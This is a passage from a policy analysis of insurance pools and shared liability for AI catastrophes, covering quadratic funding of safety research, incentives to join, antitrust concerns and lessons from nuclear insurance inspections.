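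Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, shows that the match is calculated entirely from pairs of contributors, with each pair adding twice the square root of the product of its two gifts. If five developers give $4 million each, they form ten pairs that add $8 million each, so the project receives $100 million, made up of $20 million in gifts and an $80 million match. The match is smaller when the same total is split unequally. If one developer gives $16 million and the other four give $1 million each, the project receives $64 million.

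This rule deals with free-riding by making each gift go further when others also benefit. When five members have given equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them brings the project about $5. That member will keep giving until another dollar of research is worth 20 cents to it. At that point, another dollar of research is worth $1 to the five members together, which is what it costs.

The same holds for unequal members. In the example with one gift of $16 million, an extra dollar from the large member brings the project $2, so that member stops giving when an extra dollar of research is worth 50 cents to it. An extra dollar from a small member brings $8, so each small member stops at 12.5 cents. The large member's 50 cents and the four small members' 12.5 cents each again add up to $1. Buterin and colleagues prove this result for any number of contributors, however much each values the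 project.

When members in the contribution game shared losses equally but each chose how much to spend on research, they spent $347 million in total. With quadratic funding, each would give about $46 million and the match would add $921 million, bringing research spending to the ideal $1.15 billion. The members' own contributions make up only a fifth of that total, so they work more like votes than a source of income.

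### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that contributors ignore who pays for the match. This is reasonable when a charity or a government pays. If the five members split the bill for the match equally, each would realize that a larger gift increases its own bill, and research spending would stop at about $857 million. Buterin and colleagues find that in a large group that pays for its own match, spending may stop while another dollar of research is still worth about $2 to the group. A pool can reduce this problem by fixing members' contributions in advance and never refunding unspent matching money.

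The pool also needs enough money for the match. For limited budgets, Buterin and colleagues suggest paying only a fraction of the full match. If the pool paid 10%, the project with five gifts of $4 million would receive $28 million instead of $100 million. In the contribution game, total research would fall from $1.15 billion to about $515 million, of which the members would give $368 million. This is still better than no match, but most of the improvement is lost.

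Many real programs set aside a fixed sum and spend all of it, scaling every project's match to fit. This weakens the incentive further when there are only a few contributors. If the five members considered all projects equally useful and knew that the pool would spend $100 million on matching regardless of what they gave, they would cut their combined gifts from $347 million to $247 million, and total research would not change. If they valued the projects differently, their gifts would still help direct the $100 million to the better ones.

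Scaling every match by the same fraction doesn't divide a limited budget perfectly either. In *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), Pasquini finds that some projects could still make better use of another dollar than others, especially when money is short and there are many contributors. He shows that a variant in which projects receive only money from the matching pot, and none of the contributors' gifts, divides a limited pot optimally. The members would still have to decide how large the pot should be.

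Quadratic funding accounts only for benefits to the contributors. Suppose each developer can lose only its own $20 billion and pays the pool a flat charge that doesn't fall when research makes AI safer. Each then has $200 million a year at stake, and quadratic funding would produce only $347 million of research, because developers wouldn't consider the $80 billion that a catastrophe would cost everyone else when deciding how much to contribute.

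A charge that rises and falls with the risk makes developers take this cost into account. If each developer pays $800 million a year, and the charge halves when the risk halves, each has $1 billion a year at stake and research spending reaches $1.15 billion. If the pool counts only half of any improvement when it sets the charge, spending reaches only about $900 million. This is why Trout's matching scheme depends on his risk-priced fee. Trout points out that with the fee in place, only a few developers have to coordinate, rather than the countless people an AI disaster might harm.

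The proof also assumes that funding one project does not change the value of another. This is often false in research, since one team's breakthrough can make a rival project worthless, and members could easily give too much to the two projects combined. Someone at the pool would have to notice the overlap, although Trout expects projects to need little vetting.

Some projects, such as a secure testing facility, are also useless until they are complete, so no member wants to give first. For these, Buterin and colleagues suggest a period in which contributors can pledge money and withdraw their pledges until the total is high enough. This should be easy to arrange among five companies.

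### Front companies and traded favors

A developer can cheat the formula by pretending to be several contributors. If it sends its $20 million through five front companies that give $4 million each, its project gets the same $80 million match as a project that all five developers support. With 20 front companies giving $1 million each, the project would receive $400 million in total. If the developer controls the project, it can spend this money on work it would have done anyway. If the pool pays only 10% of the match, the project with 20 front companies still receives $58 million, nearly three times what the developer gave.

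Buterin and colleagues consider identity checks essential. They also recommend auditing small groups that receive a lot of money, with penalties much larger than the amount gained by fraud. The identities of a five-member pool's contributors would be known, so the pool could refuse gifts from anyone else. The rules would have to treat each member and its subsidiaries as one contributor.

Collusion between real members is harder to stop. Suppose the five developers each give $4 million to a worthless project and split the $100 million it receives. Each gets back $20 million, for a profit of $16 million. If one of them secretly gives nothing, the project receives $64 million and that developer's share is $12.8 million, which is less than the $16 million profit it would have made by contributing.

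The outcome changes if the pool pays only 10% of the match. The project receives $28 million, and each conspirator makes $1.6 million. A conspirator that gives nothing while the others contribute receives a fifth of $20.8 million, or about $4.2 million, so everyone has a reason to back out. Buterin and colleagues give a similar example with 100 conspirators and also conclude that a low matching rate helps prevent collusion. A higher rate produces more research but is easier to exploit, so the pool has to choose between the two.

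Members might agree to fund each other's projects without planning a fraud. Suppose two developers each have $4 million for their own research project. If each backs only its own, neither gets a match. If each gives $2 million to both projects, each project receives $8 million. If one accepts the other's $2 million but puts all $4 million of its own into its own project, that project gets about $11.7 million and the other gets $2 million. In a single round, both would be tempted to break the agreement. Pasquini shows that they can sustain it when rounds repeat without a known end, because a developer that cheats this year can expect no help next year. A pool's members would meet every year and know exactly who had supported whom.

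Contributors can also distort the result if they value one another's gains. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding then pays for more than the ideal amount, because the formula counts the same benefit more than once. If each hypothetical developer valued a dollar saved by any other member at ten cents, total research spending would rise from $1.15 billion to $1.32 billion. Among real developers, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Google owns part of Anthropic, so a pool might treat each pair as one contributor.

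### What happened in real funding rounds

Most of the evidence comes from Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding since about 2019 to support open-source software and other public goods, mainly around the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Foundations and companies supply a pot of matching money, and anyone can donate to projects Gitcoin has approved.

Pasquini studied two rounds from late 2020. In the first, 1,234 people gave to 249 projects, and about 80% of donations were below $10. Within four days, the pots in the main categories were too small to pay the full match, and by the end of the round the full match would have required about 12 to 20 times the available money. The next round had smaller pots and about four times as many donors. Its full match would have required close to 50 times the available money in two categories and 120 times in a third.

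People gave less as the match became less generous, as the theory predicts. But when Gitcoin unexpectedly added 25% to the main pots during the earlier round, donations did not noticeably increase. Pasquini explains that the shortage was already so severe that the extra money hardly changed the matching rate. About 20% of the donations that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated by those projects' teams. Some teams may have been trading favors, but teams in the same field might also like one another's work.

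A pool with five members would need far less matching money than one with 1,000. If everyone gives the same amount, the full match is at most four times the gifts with five donors, but 999 times the gifts with 1,000. Gitcoin's chronic shortages of matching money are therefore mostly a problem for large crowds, but its problems with reciprocal giving could be worse among five companies.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who had managed Gitcoin rounds without working for the company. Six said that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. Donors had little time to read every description, so they supported names they recognized, and good marketing could bring in more money than good work. One manager thought this corrected itself, because heavily promoted projects that delivered nothing eventually lost support.

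Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed a modified formula that pays a match when people from different social groups support the same project. Since Gitcoin introduced it in late 2023, 32 of 38 rounds have used it, alone or mixed with the original. All eight round managers thought it distributed money better, though four worried it would give people less reason to take part. The researchers were evaluating their own formula, but the managers were free to keep the original. AI developers' research teams will probably judge safety projects better than hobbyists judge unfamiliar software, so popularity may mislead them less.

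The platform's more recent software rounds have become smaller, as figures in Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* show.

| Round | Matching money | Donations | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | $1,518,000 | $294,972 | 28,190 |
| April 2025 | $600,000 | $95,278 | 9,991 |
| October 2025 | $300,000 | $36,657 | 1,286 |

The October 2025 round admitted only 64 projects, down from 496 a year earlier, and ran on a different website, so the fall in donors does not prove that people had lost interest in quadratic funding. The organizers also mention donor fatigue and a general slowdown in funding for public goods. Donations fell from 19% of the matching money to 12%, so sponsors supplied nearly all of the money.

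To keep out fake donors, the organizers required a minimum score on an identity check and matched only donations above $1, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*. These precautions suit a public website better than a club of five known companies, where private agreements would be a greater risk than fake donors.

Gitcoin itself no longer relies on one formula. Its late 2025 program, which included the October software round, gave out more than $1.8 million across six fields. It combined quadratic funding with other methods, such as rewarding projects after they had produced results. An AI pool could also divide its budget by type of work. Its own engineers could handle incidents and common tests, a board could fund work that is too speculative for members, and members could use matching to choose between projects they understand well. Trout says quadratic funding needs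 more tests, and a pool could start by using a small part of its budget to match gifts. No developers have yet tried quadratic funding for safety research, where a handful of rivals would decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

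## Getting developers to join and stay

In the contribution game, society does best when all five hypothetical developers share losses and set a binding research budget. But each developer would lose money by joining the pool. Outside any pool, it has a 1% chance each year of losing $20 billion, an expected cost of $200 million. Inside the binding pool, it pays $230 million a year for its share of the research and expects to pay another $100 million for catastrophes, or $330 million in total. The research cuts the risk to a tenth, but members must pay for harm they could leave unpaid outside the pool.

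### What a developer saves by leaving

Suppose four developers stay and the fifth leaves. The four can raise $80 billion after a catastrophe and have a 4% chance of needing it, so without research they would expect to lose $3.2 billion a year. Their best research budget is $500 million × ln 6.4, or about $928 million, which cuts the risk to 16% of its original level. If they publish the results, the fifth developer gets the same reduction for free and expects to pay only about $31 million a year.

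If the pool kept its research from outsiders, the leaver's expected cost would rise back to $200 million, which is still $130 million less than the cost of membership.

| Situation | Yearly cost to each member | Yearly cost to a developer outside |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | – | $200 million |
| All five join | $330 million | – |
| Four join and publish their research | $357 million | $31 million |
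| Four join and withhold their research | $357 million | $200 million |

Developers would keep leaving until there was no pool left, because membership would still cost about $380 million in a pool of three and $368 million in a pool of two. Withholding research from a developer that leaves also harms the public. Without the research, that developer causes an expected $1 billion of damage a year, compared with $156 million if it can use the four members' work.

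These figures treat bankruptcy as a $20 billion loss. If bankruptcy cost each developer's owners more than about $40 billion, counting lost future profits, joining a five-member pool that kept its research to members would be cheaper than staying out, because the research would protect those profits too. A pool that published its research would still lose members, because a developer that left would still pay only $31 million and could use the research the other four funded. Those four would fund more research the more their owners had at stake.

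### Subsidies, liability caps and licenses

The full pool raises the developers' combined yearly cost from $1 billion to $1.65 billion, but it saves victims and taxpayers $4 billion. A government could therefore pay developers to join for less than the pool saves. If the pool withheld its research, a subsidy of just over $130 million a year for each member would be enough, or about $650 million in total. If the pool published its research, each member would need more than $299 million a year, or about $1.5 billion in total. Voters might still object to paying some of the world's richest companies to cover damage they cause.

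A liability cap costs the treasury nothing up front. Suppose a law limits each member's share of any catastrophe to $5.4 billion, while developers outside the pool remain liable for everything they own. The five members would then choose a research budget of about $500 million, and membership would cost $200 million a year, the same as staying out of a pool that withholds its research. After a catastrophe, victims would receive about $27 billion instead of $20 billion. The public's expected cost would be about $1.3 billion a year, much less than the original $4 billion but more than with an uncapped pool.

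Illinois lawmakers considered a looser bargain in 2026. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Senate Bill 3444 would have freed developers from liability for massive harms if they had published safety plans and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill requiring independent audits. A liability cap for pool members would require more of developers, who would still pay billions of dollars after a catastrophe. But the two companies' disagreement suggests that not all developers would welcome a cap.

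A government could also refuse to buy from developers outside the pool. To outweigh the extra $130 million, its contracts would have to earn a developer at least that much profit each year, which would take $650 million of sales at a 20% profit margin. This policy might attract a company that sells widely to government but would do little to attract one that sells mainly to consumers.

A license to sell frontier models would be worth far more, because a developer without one would lose the whole market. AI Frontiers suggests making a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover a condition of such a license, and compares this to the liability requirements for nuclear facilities and offshore drilling. Such a condition would in effect be a legal mandate, and it would work even if membership were unprofitable, as long as joining cost developers less than leaving the business.

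### Contracts that bind only if others sign

A developer might be willing to join a full pool but not a small one. An assurance contract addresses this problem by binding signers only if enough others sign. It cannot help the original pool, because even with all five members, each would pay $330 million instead of $200 million, so no developer would sign.

Requiring everyone to sign works better with a subsidy. Suppose the government offers each member $150 million a year, which lowers the cost of membership to $180 million, and the contract takes effect only if all five developers sign. A developer that refuses stops the pool from forming and pays $200 million, so signing is cheaper even if the pool would have published its research. The requirement cuts the subsidy needed from $299 million to $130 million each.

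If only four of the five developers had to sign, each would hope to be the one that stayed out, because its expected costs would be only $31 million. But a contract that needs all five signatures gives each developer a veto, which it could use to demand a larger subsidy.

Developers also might not sign at all, because one that expects a rival to refuse gains nothing by signing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a variant, the dominant assurance contract, that pays the signers if the threshold is missed. Suppose it pays them $10 million each. A developer that signs then gains $10 million if another refuses and $20 million a year if none does, so it should sign regardless of what it expects the others to do. If they all follow this reasoning, the pool forms and the organizer doesn't pay the bonus.

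Without the subsidy, the bonus would backfire. Four developers could sign expecting the fifth to refuse, and collect $40 million between them even though the pool never forms. Tabarrok's contract can reassure developers that the others will join, but it doesn't make joining worthwhile if the pool itself is a bad deal for them.

### Who joins a voluntary pool

Real developers also differ in how dangerous they are, and each knows more about its own safeguards than the pool does. Suppose the five developers' yearly risks are 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%, and that customers and investors value cover, so each developer would pay up to 25% more than its own expected claims. A pool that covers $80 billion per catastrophe and cannot tell which members are riskier would charge each of them the average, $800 million a year.

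The two safest developers would pay at most $200 million and $600 million, so they leave. The average risk of the other three is 1.4%, which raises the charge to $1.12 billion. The third developer would pay at most $1 billion, so it leaves too. That leaves the two most dangerous developers, each paying $1.28 billion. This is adverse selection. Charging members according to their own risk prevents it only if the pool can measure that risk. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify developers' safety, partly because insurers know much less than the companies they cover.

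Overconfidence could instead keep the riskiest developers out. Trout points out that overconfident people buy too little insurance, and that the company most willing to race toward powerful AI agents probably also underestimates the danger most. He also cites a study of American drivers in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. A voluntary pool could therefore lose the safest developers because of the price, or the most reckless because they are complacent about their risk. A legal duty to join would keep both groups in, although careful developers would still subsidize reckless ones if the charge were flat.

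### Trout's two mandates

Trout thinks most of the benefit of compulsory insurance depends on how the law defines it, and he compares a mandate he expects to fail with one he favors.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
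| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread failures of AI agents |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. Insurers that specialize in unusual risks would compete to sell cover. Many would set prices low to win customers and then learn about the risk from claims, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophes. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophic harms if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers they own, which would do little to correct the developers' overconfidence.

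The narrow mandate would force someone to study catastrophes in advance, but ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover them. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, although a hypothetical developer with a 1% risk would expect to claim only $3 million. He expects insurers to stop offering enough cover somewhere beyond $500 million. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gave the Financial Times a similar figure, saying insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company.

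Trout wants to keep a lack of insurance from stopping AI development, so he proposes an incentive and a threat. The incentive is the chance to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If the developers failed to agree, the government would form a joint underwriting association and compel insurers to provide the cover. The association would charge more and would probably invest less in prevention. The threat matters because, as in the membership calculation, developers have little reason to form a mutual if they can go without cover instead.

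Barring captives matters for the same reason. If Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, the mutual would lose two of its largest potential members, leaving smaller developers to share the costs.

The proposed $2 billion limit would cover only 2% of the losses from the hypothetical catastrophe. With a 5% chance of a claim each year, the mutual would expect to pay $100 million a year, and the first dollar it spent on shared research would reduce expected claims by only 20 cents. The limit would have to exceed $10 billion before such research paid for itself. If members also counted the $20 billion each could lose beyond the policy, they would agree to spend about $394 million, roughly a third of the ideal budget. Trout's mandate might therefore create an expert inspector well before a large research fund.

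Trout's employer, AIUC, could benefit from such a mandate. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported his research.

### Developers or the businesses that use their models

A law could instead require businesses that build products on a frontier model to carry insurance. These businesses are closer to the customers, but requiring only them to carry it could make the model's developer less careful.

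*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a business that adapts it. The two agree on how to split the revenue, which rises with the product's final level of safety. The developer then chooses how much safety work to do, and the business can add more. Each pays for its own work, and the cost rises with the square of the amount.

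The table applies their formulas to the simplest case, in which the two have equal costs and split the revenue evenly. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety required by law | Developer's safety work | Business's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 from the business | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
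| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the business | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the law requires less safety than the two companies would have provided anyway. But the developer can now stop its own safety work, because the business must still reach 0.38. The developer loses some revenue but saves all of its costs, and ends up very slightly better off. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard will backfire like this for any revenue split in which both companies get a share. The effect is larger when the developer's share is larger.

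In the third row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. A simple promise from the business would not secure this result, because the business works last and would do better to cut its effort once the developer had finished. The law makes the promise credible, much as an assurance contract does for promises among developers.

The model covers safety standards rather than insurance, and it doesn't include catastrophes. The same thing could happen with insurance if insurers made businesses add safeguards and the developer relied on them. This is a good reason to put the main duty on frontier developers, who can change the underlying AI model, and to keep some responsibility on the businesses that use it.

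The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. Businesses that only use an AI model are exempt from this new liability but remain liable under existing law. The bill also voids contracts that make those businesses reimburse the developer. It does not require anyone to carry insurance, so a hypothetical developer would still pay at most $20 billion.

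### Foreign developers, open models and newcomers

The model bill would apply whenever a catastrophe harmed a resident of the state, or people there had access to the AI model. This scope is broad, but a court may struggle to collect from a foreign company that has few assets in the country. If developers had to prove they had cover before selling there, money that a court could collect would already be in place. This requirement would not help if the developer sold nothing in the country and the damage came from abroad.

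A developer that releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot withdraw it later and might leave the pool while copies are still in use. The model bill would hold the developer liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from the released model and from models derived from it. A pool could likewise collect five years of contributions at the time of release, which would come to $4 billion at the $800 million a year in the invented example. Few developers could afford to give away a model on those terms, so the pool would need to judge each release on its actual danger.

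High charges could also keep new companies out of the market. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. The regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would similarly exempt smaller companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would apply only to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The exemption protects competition, but it leaves out small companies with dangerous models, and those companies are the least able to pay for the damage.

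If the law makes cover compulsory and only one mutual sells it, the existing members could keep a rival out of business by refusing it membership. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee newcomers admission on published terms and a right of appeal to someone other than their competitors.

### Antitrust law

A pool is an agreement between competitors, so American developers would have to consider the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies from working together on safety, even when that fear has little basis. Felstead lists sharing incident reports and computing power among the useful forms of cooperation, and warns of legal risk if companies restrict output or exchange commercial secrets.

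Of the things a backstop pool could do, sharing technical reports of failures probably carries the least antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise concerns if properly designed. Setting contributions is riskier because members might have to disclose their training plans. Independent staff could collect this information and tell each member only its own charge.

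The pool's antitrust risk would be greatest if it withdrew a member's compulsory cover until the member delayed a model, because rivals would then be helping to decide when that member could sell. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat agreements to slow AI development as restrictions on output. It adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risks of joint research, offers only partial protection.

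Developers also lack official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Mondaq reported in October that the Justice Department was considering new guidance. In the meantime, a group of developers can describe its plan to the department and ask whether it would object.

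Officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work is already legal. OpenAI told reporters in September that it could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind without a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear it would strengthen the largest developers.

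Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that the proposal had become part of an annual defense bill. As described, the exemption would apply to a pool's incident reports but not to contributions to the pool or its conditions for coverage.

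### Whether any law requires cover

As of December 1, 2026, no US federal, US state or EU law appears to require frontier developers to carry catastrophe insurance or join a pool. Judging by published summaries, none of the main American bills would require it either.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft bill includes similar duties. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that senators were separately discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions, although President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI.

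State laws follow much the same pattern. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the California law, unlike an earlier bill the governor vetoed, does not focus on making developers liable for harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills with international rules and found four recurring measures: safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

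KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes the proposal closest to a pool's research budget, a bill by State Senator Josh Becker that would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, with independent verification. Developers might prefer this to a pool. If each hypothetical developer had to spend $230 million a year on published research but bore only its own losses, its total cost would be about $250 million a year, compared with $330 million in the pool. The research would be just as good if developers published their work and chose projects useful to their rivals, as a pool would require, but victims and taxpayers would still bear an expected $400 million a year.

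The politics may soon change. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That version might leave a state free to require insurance. Another House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Such a law would make staying outside a pool more expensive for a developer that now expects to escape liability. But in the invented example, the developer already loses everything it has after a catastrophe, so easier lawsuits would not change the $200 million it expects to pay.

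## Keeping covered developers careful

A developer that joins a pool has less to lose from accidents it could have paid for alone. Suppose one of the five invented developers causes a $20 billion loss. Outside a pool, it pays all of it. If the five members share the loss equally, it pays $4 billion, so its stake in avoiding the accident falls by 80%. If the pool has a $10 billion retention, the developer pays the first $10 billion and a fifth of the rest, which comes to $12 billion, so its stake falls by 40% instead of 80%.

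The smaller stake affects which precautions the developer buys. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, a safeguard that halves this chance saves society $100 million a year. The developer would save the full $100 million without cover, but only $60 million with the retention and $20 million under equal sharing. If the safeguard cost $80 million a year, a developer with either kind of cover would reject it.

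The table shows what the developer at fault would pay after losses of different sizes. Under the exhaustion rule, its peers pay only once it has nothing left.

| Loss | No pool | Equal sharing | $10 billion retention | Exhaustion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
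| $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

Moral hazard is worst for losses that a developer could have paid itself. The exhaustion rule avoids moral hazard for losses of any size. Friedman compares the developer's own assets to the deductible on an ordinary insurance policy. He would still consider having the pool pay earlier if a developer's collapse might interrupt important safety work or send its staff to a less scrupulous rival.

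Under the exhaustion rule, the peers would owe nothing for a $20 billion loss, so they would also have no financial reason to look for faults that could cause one. With the $10 billion retention, each would owe $2 billion. Friedman argues that some moral hazard can be useful among rivals, because a member that expects the others to become reckless has more reason to put pressure on them. This works only if members can see what the others are doing and have some way of stopping it.

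### What the pool can do about a careless member

The simplest control is to make cover conditional on certain safeguards, which the pool can require without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. Friedman would offer basic cover to developers that meet minimum standards and further layers of cover to those that do more.

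Repricing depends more on measurement. With the $10 billion retention, the expected cost to a developer's peers of its $20 billion accident is $80 million a year. If the pool charged the developer that amount, and halved the charge once it found that the safeguard had halved the risk, the developer would receive the $40 million of benefit that would otherwise go to its peers.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects insurers to write one-year AI policies and reassess a developer whenever its activities change significantly. A new frontier training run, the release of an open-weight model, or the discovery of capabilities the insurer had not evaluated would prompt a reassessment.

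The controls require different amounts of access.

| Control | What the pool does | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of cover | Requires certain safeguards | Security settings, and training records if the conditions cover training |
| Inspections | Tests models and interviews staff | Models, training records and incident logs |
| Repricing | Changes the contribution | Compute and revenue for a rough price, models and training records for an individual one |
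| Refusal | Declines to cover a developer or model | The model and its test results before release |
| Expulsion | Ends membership after a serious breach | Proof of the breach, usually from an inspection |
| Repayment | Recovers money it paid for a member | The member's accounts, and incident logs if repayment depends on fault |

Refusing cover gives an insurer power over a company that cannot operate without insurance. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with an insurance engineer, the broker's head of nuclear says that insurers' engineering reviews quietly determine whether new projects go ahead. WTW earns money from arranging such insurance, but the claim is plausible where the law requires cover. AI developers can still operate without catastrophe cover, and CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI risks instead of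 setting standards for them.

Expulsion from a voluntary pool might even benefit a developer, since it would pay far less than a member and could still use the research that the others published. If the law required membership, expulsion could put a company out of business, so the pool might hesitate to expel anyone. A more practical penalty would be to raise a careless member's retention. Raising it from $10 billion to $20 billion would once again make the developer bear the whole loss from the $20 billion accident, while keeping the developer under inspection.

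The pool could also treat its payments as loans, as Friedman suggests. In the $20 billion example, the peers pay $8 billion. A developer that later repaid all of it would have as much at stake as one without cover, and one that repaid half would have $16 billion at stake. A developer that expects to be bankrupt has little reason to worry about repayment, so the pool also needs controls that work before an accident.

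### What nuclear inspections achieved

Nuclear power offers the closest example of an insurer that inspects a few very dangerous customers. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint underwriting association that covers American reactors' liability to the public, describes this work in *Engineering for Safety*. Its engineers inspect the sites, recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful, and collect information for setting premiums. The staff includes specialists in plant operations and radiation safety, who also review unusual events and planned changes to plants.

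The inspectors' findings determine a plant's Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its basic premium. Trout, citing research by John Gudgel, reports that the factor correlates with the government regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually confidential. This suggests the insurer can tell better plants from worse ones. The correlation does not show that the surcharge made any plant safer, because the insurer may just have noticed the same problems as the regulator.

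Trout also describes a 1981 study that inferred an accident rate from insurance premiums. The insurers appeared to expect serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. This is encouraging for a pool that has to price rare disasters, but insurers also add margins for profit and uncertainty, so their high premiums may partly reflect caution.

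American Nuclear Insurers provides the first $500 million of cover for a large reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society. That is less than 4% of the private money available under the Price-Anderson Act, but it has been enough to support a permanent team of inspectors. An AI pool with fairly modest coverage limits might likewise justify serious inspections.

The operators themselves inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. No law required them to do so, and they pay for it. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear commentator, writes that the accident made operators realize that the Price-Anderson Act had turned them into one another's insurers. INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators who know where to look for trouble. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside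 INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

Devanney is openly contemptuous of the government's inspectors, so his comparison of them with INPO's calls for some caution. Reddy gives a similar but more modest account, in which fear of paying for others' negligence was only part of the reason for INPO. Either account supports Friedman's prediction that shared liability can lead rivals to inspect one another. But on Devanney's account, the operators already shared liability before Three Mile Island and did not understand what that meant until a reactor melted down.

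The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected the same plants throughout, and it tightened its rules after the accident. American Nuclear Insurers describes its inspections as a supplement to the commission's and INPO's. Without a comparable group of plants that only the government inspected, nobody can say how much the insurers improved safety. Operators also had their own reasons to avoid accidents, which can destroy an expensive plant.

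Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats nuclear insurance as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, and traces its effect on safety through successive renewals of the Price-Anderson Act. This kind of history can show how the partners influenced one another, but it cannot isolate the insurers' contribution. The NRC's report to Congress on the act is not fully independent of the insurers, because specialists from American Nuclear Insurers contributed significantly to it.

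### Law firms and other mutuals

The mutuals that insure large American law firms are an example of how members can be kept careful without a government inspector in every office. Friedman notes that the firms could have bought professional liability insurance on the open market instead. Partners at one firm can judge another firm's procedures, and they have a reason to, because they help pay for its mistakes. Trout cites research on legal malpractice insurance as evidence that peer pressure can be a very efficient way to monitor members.

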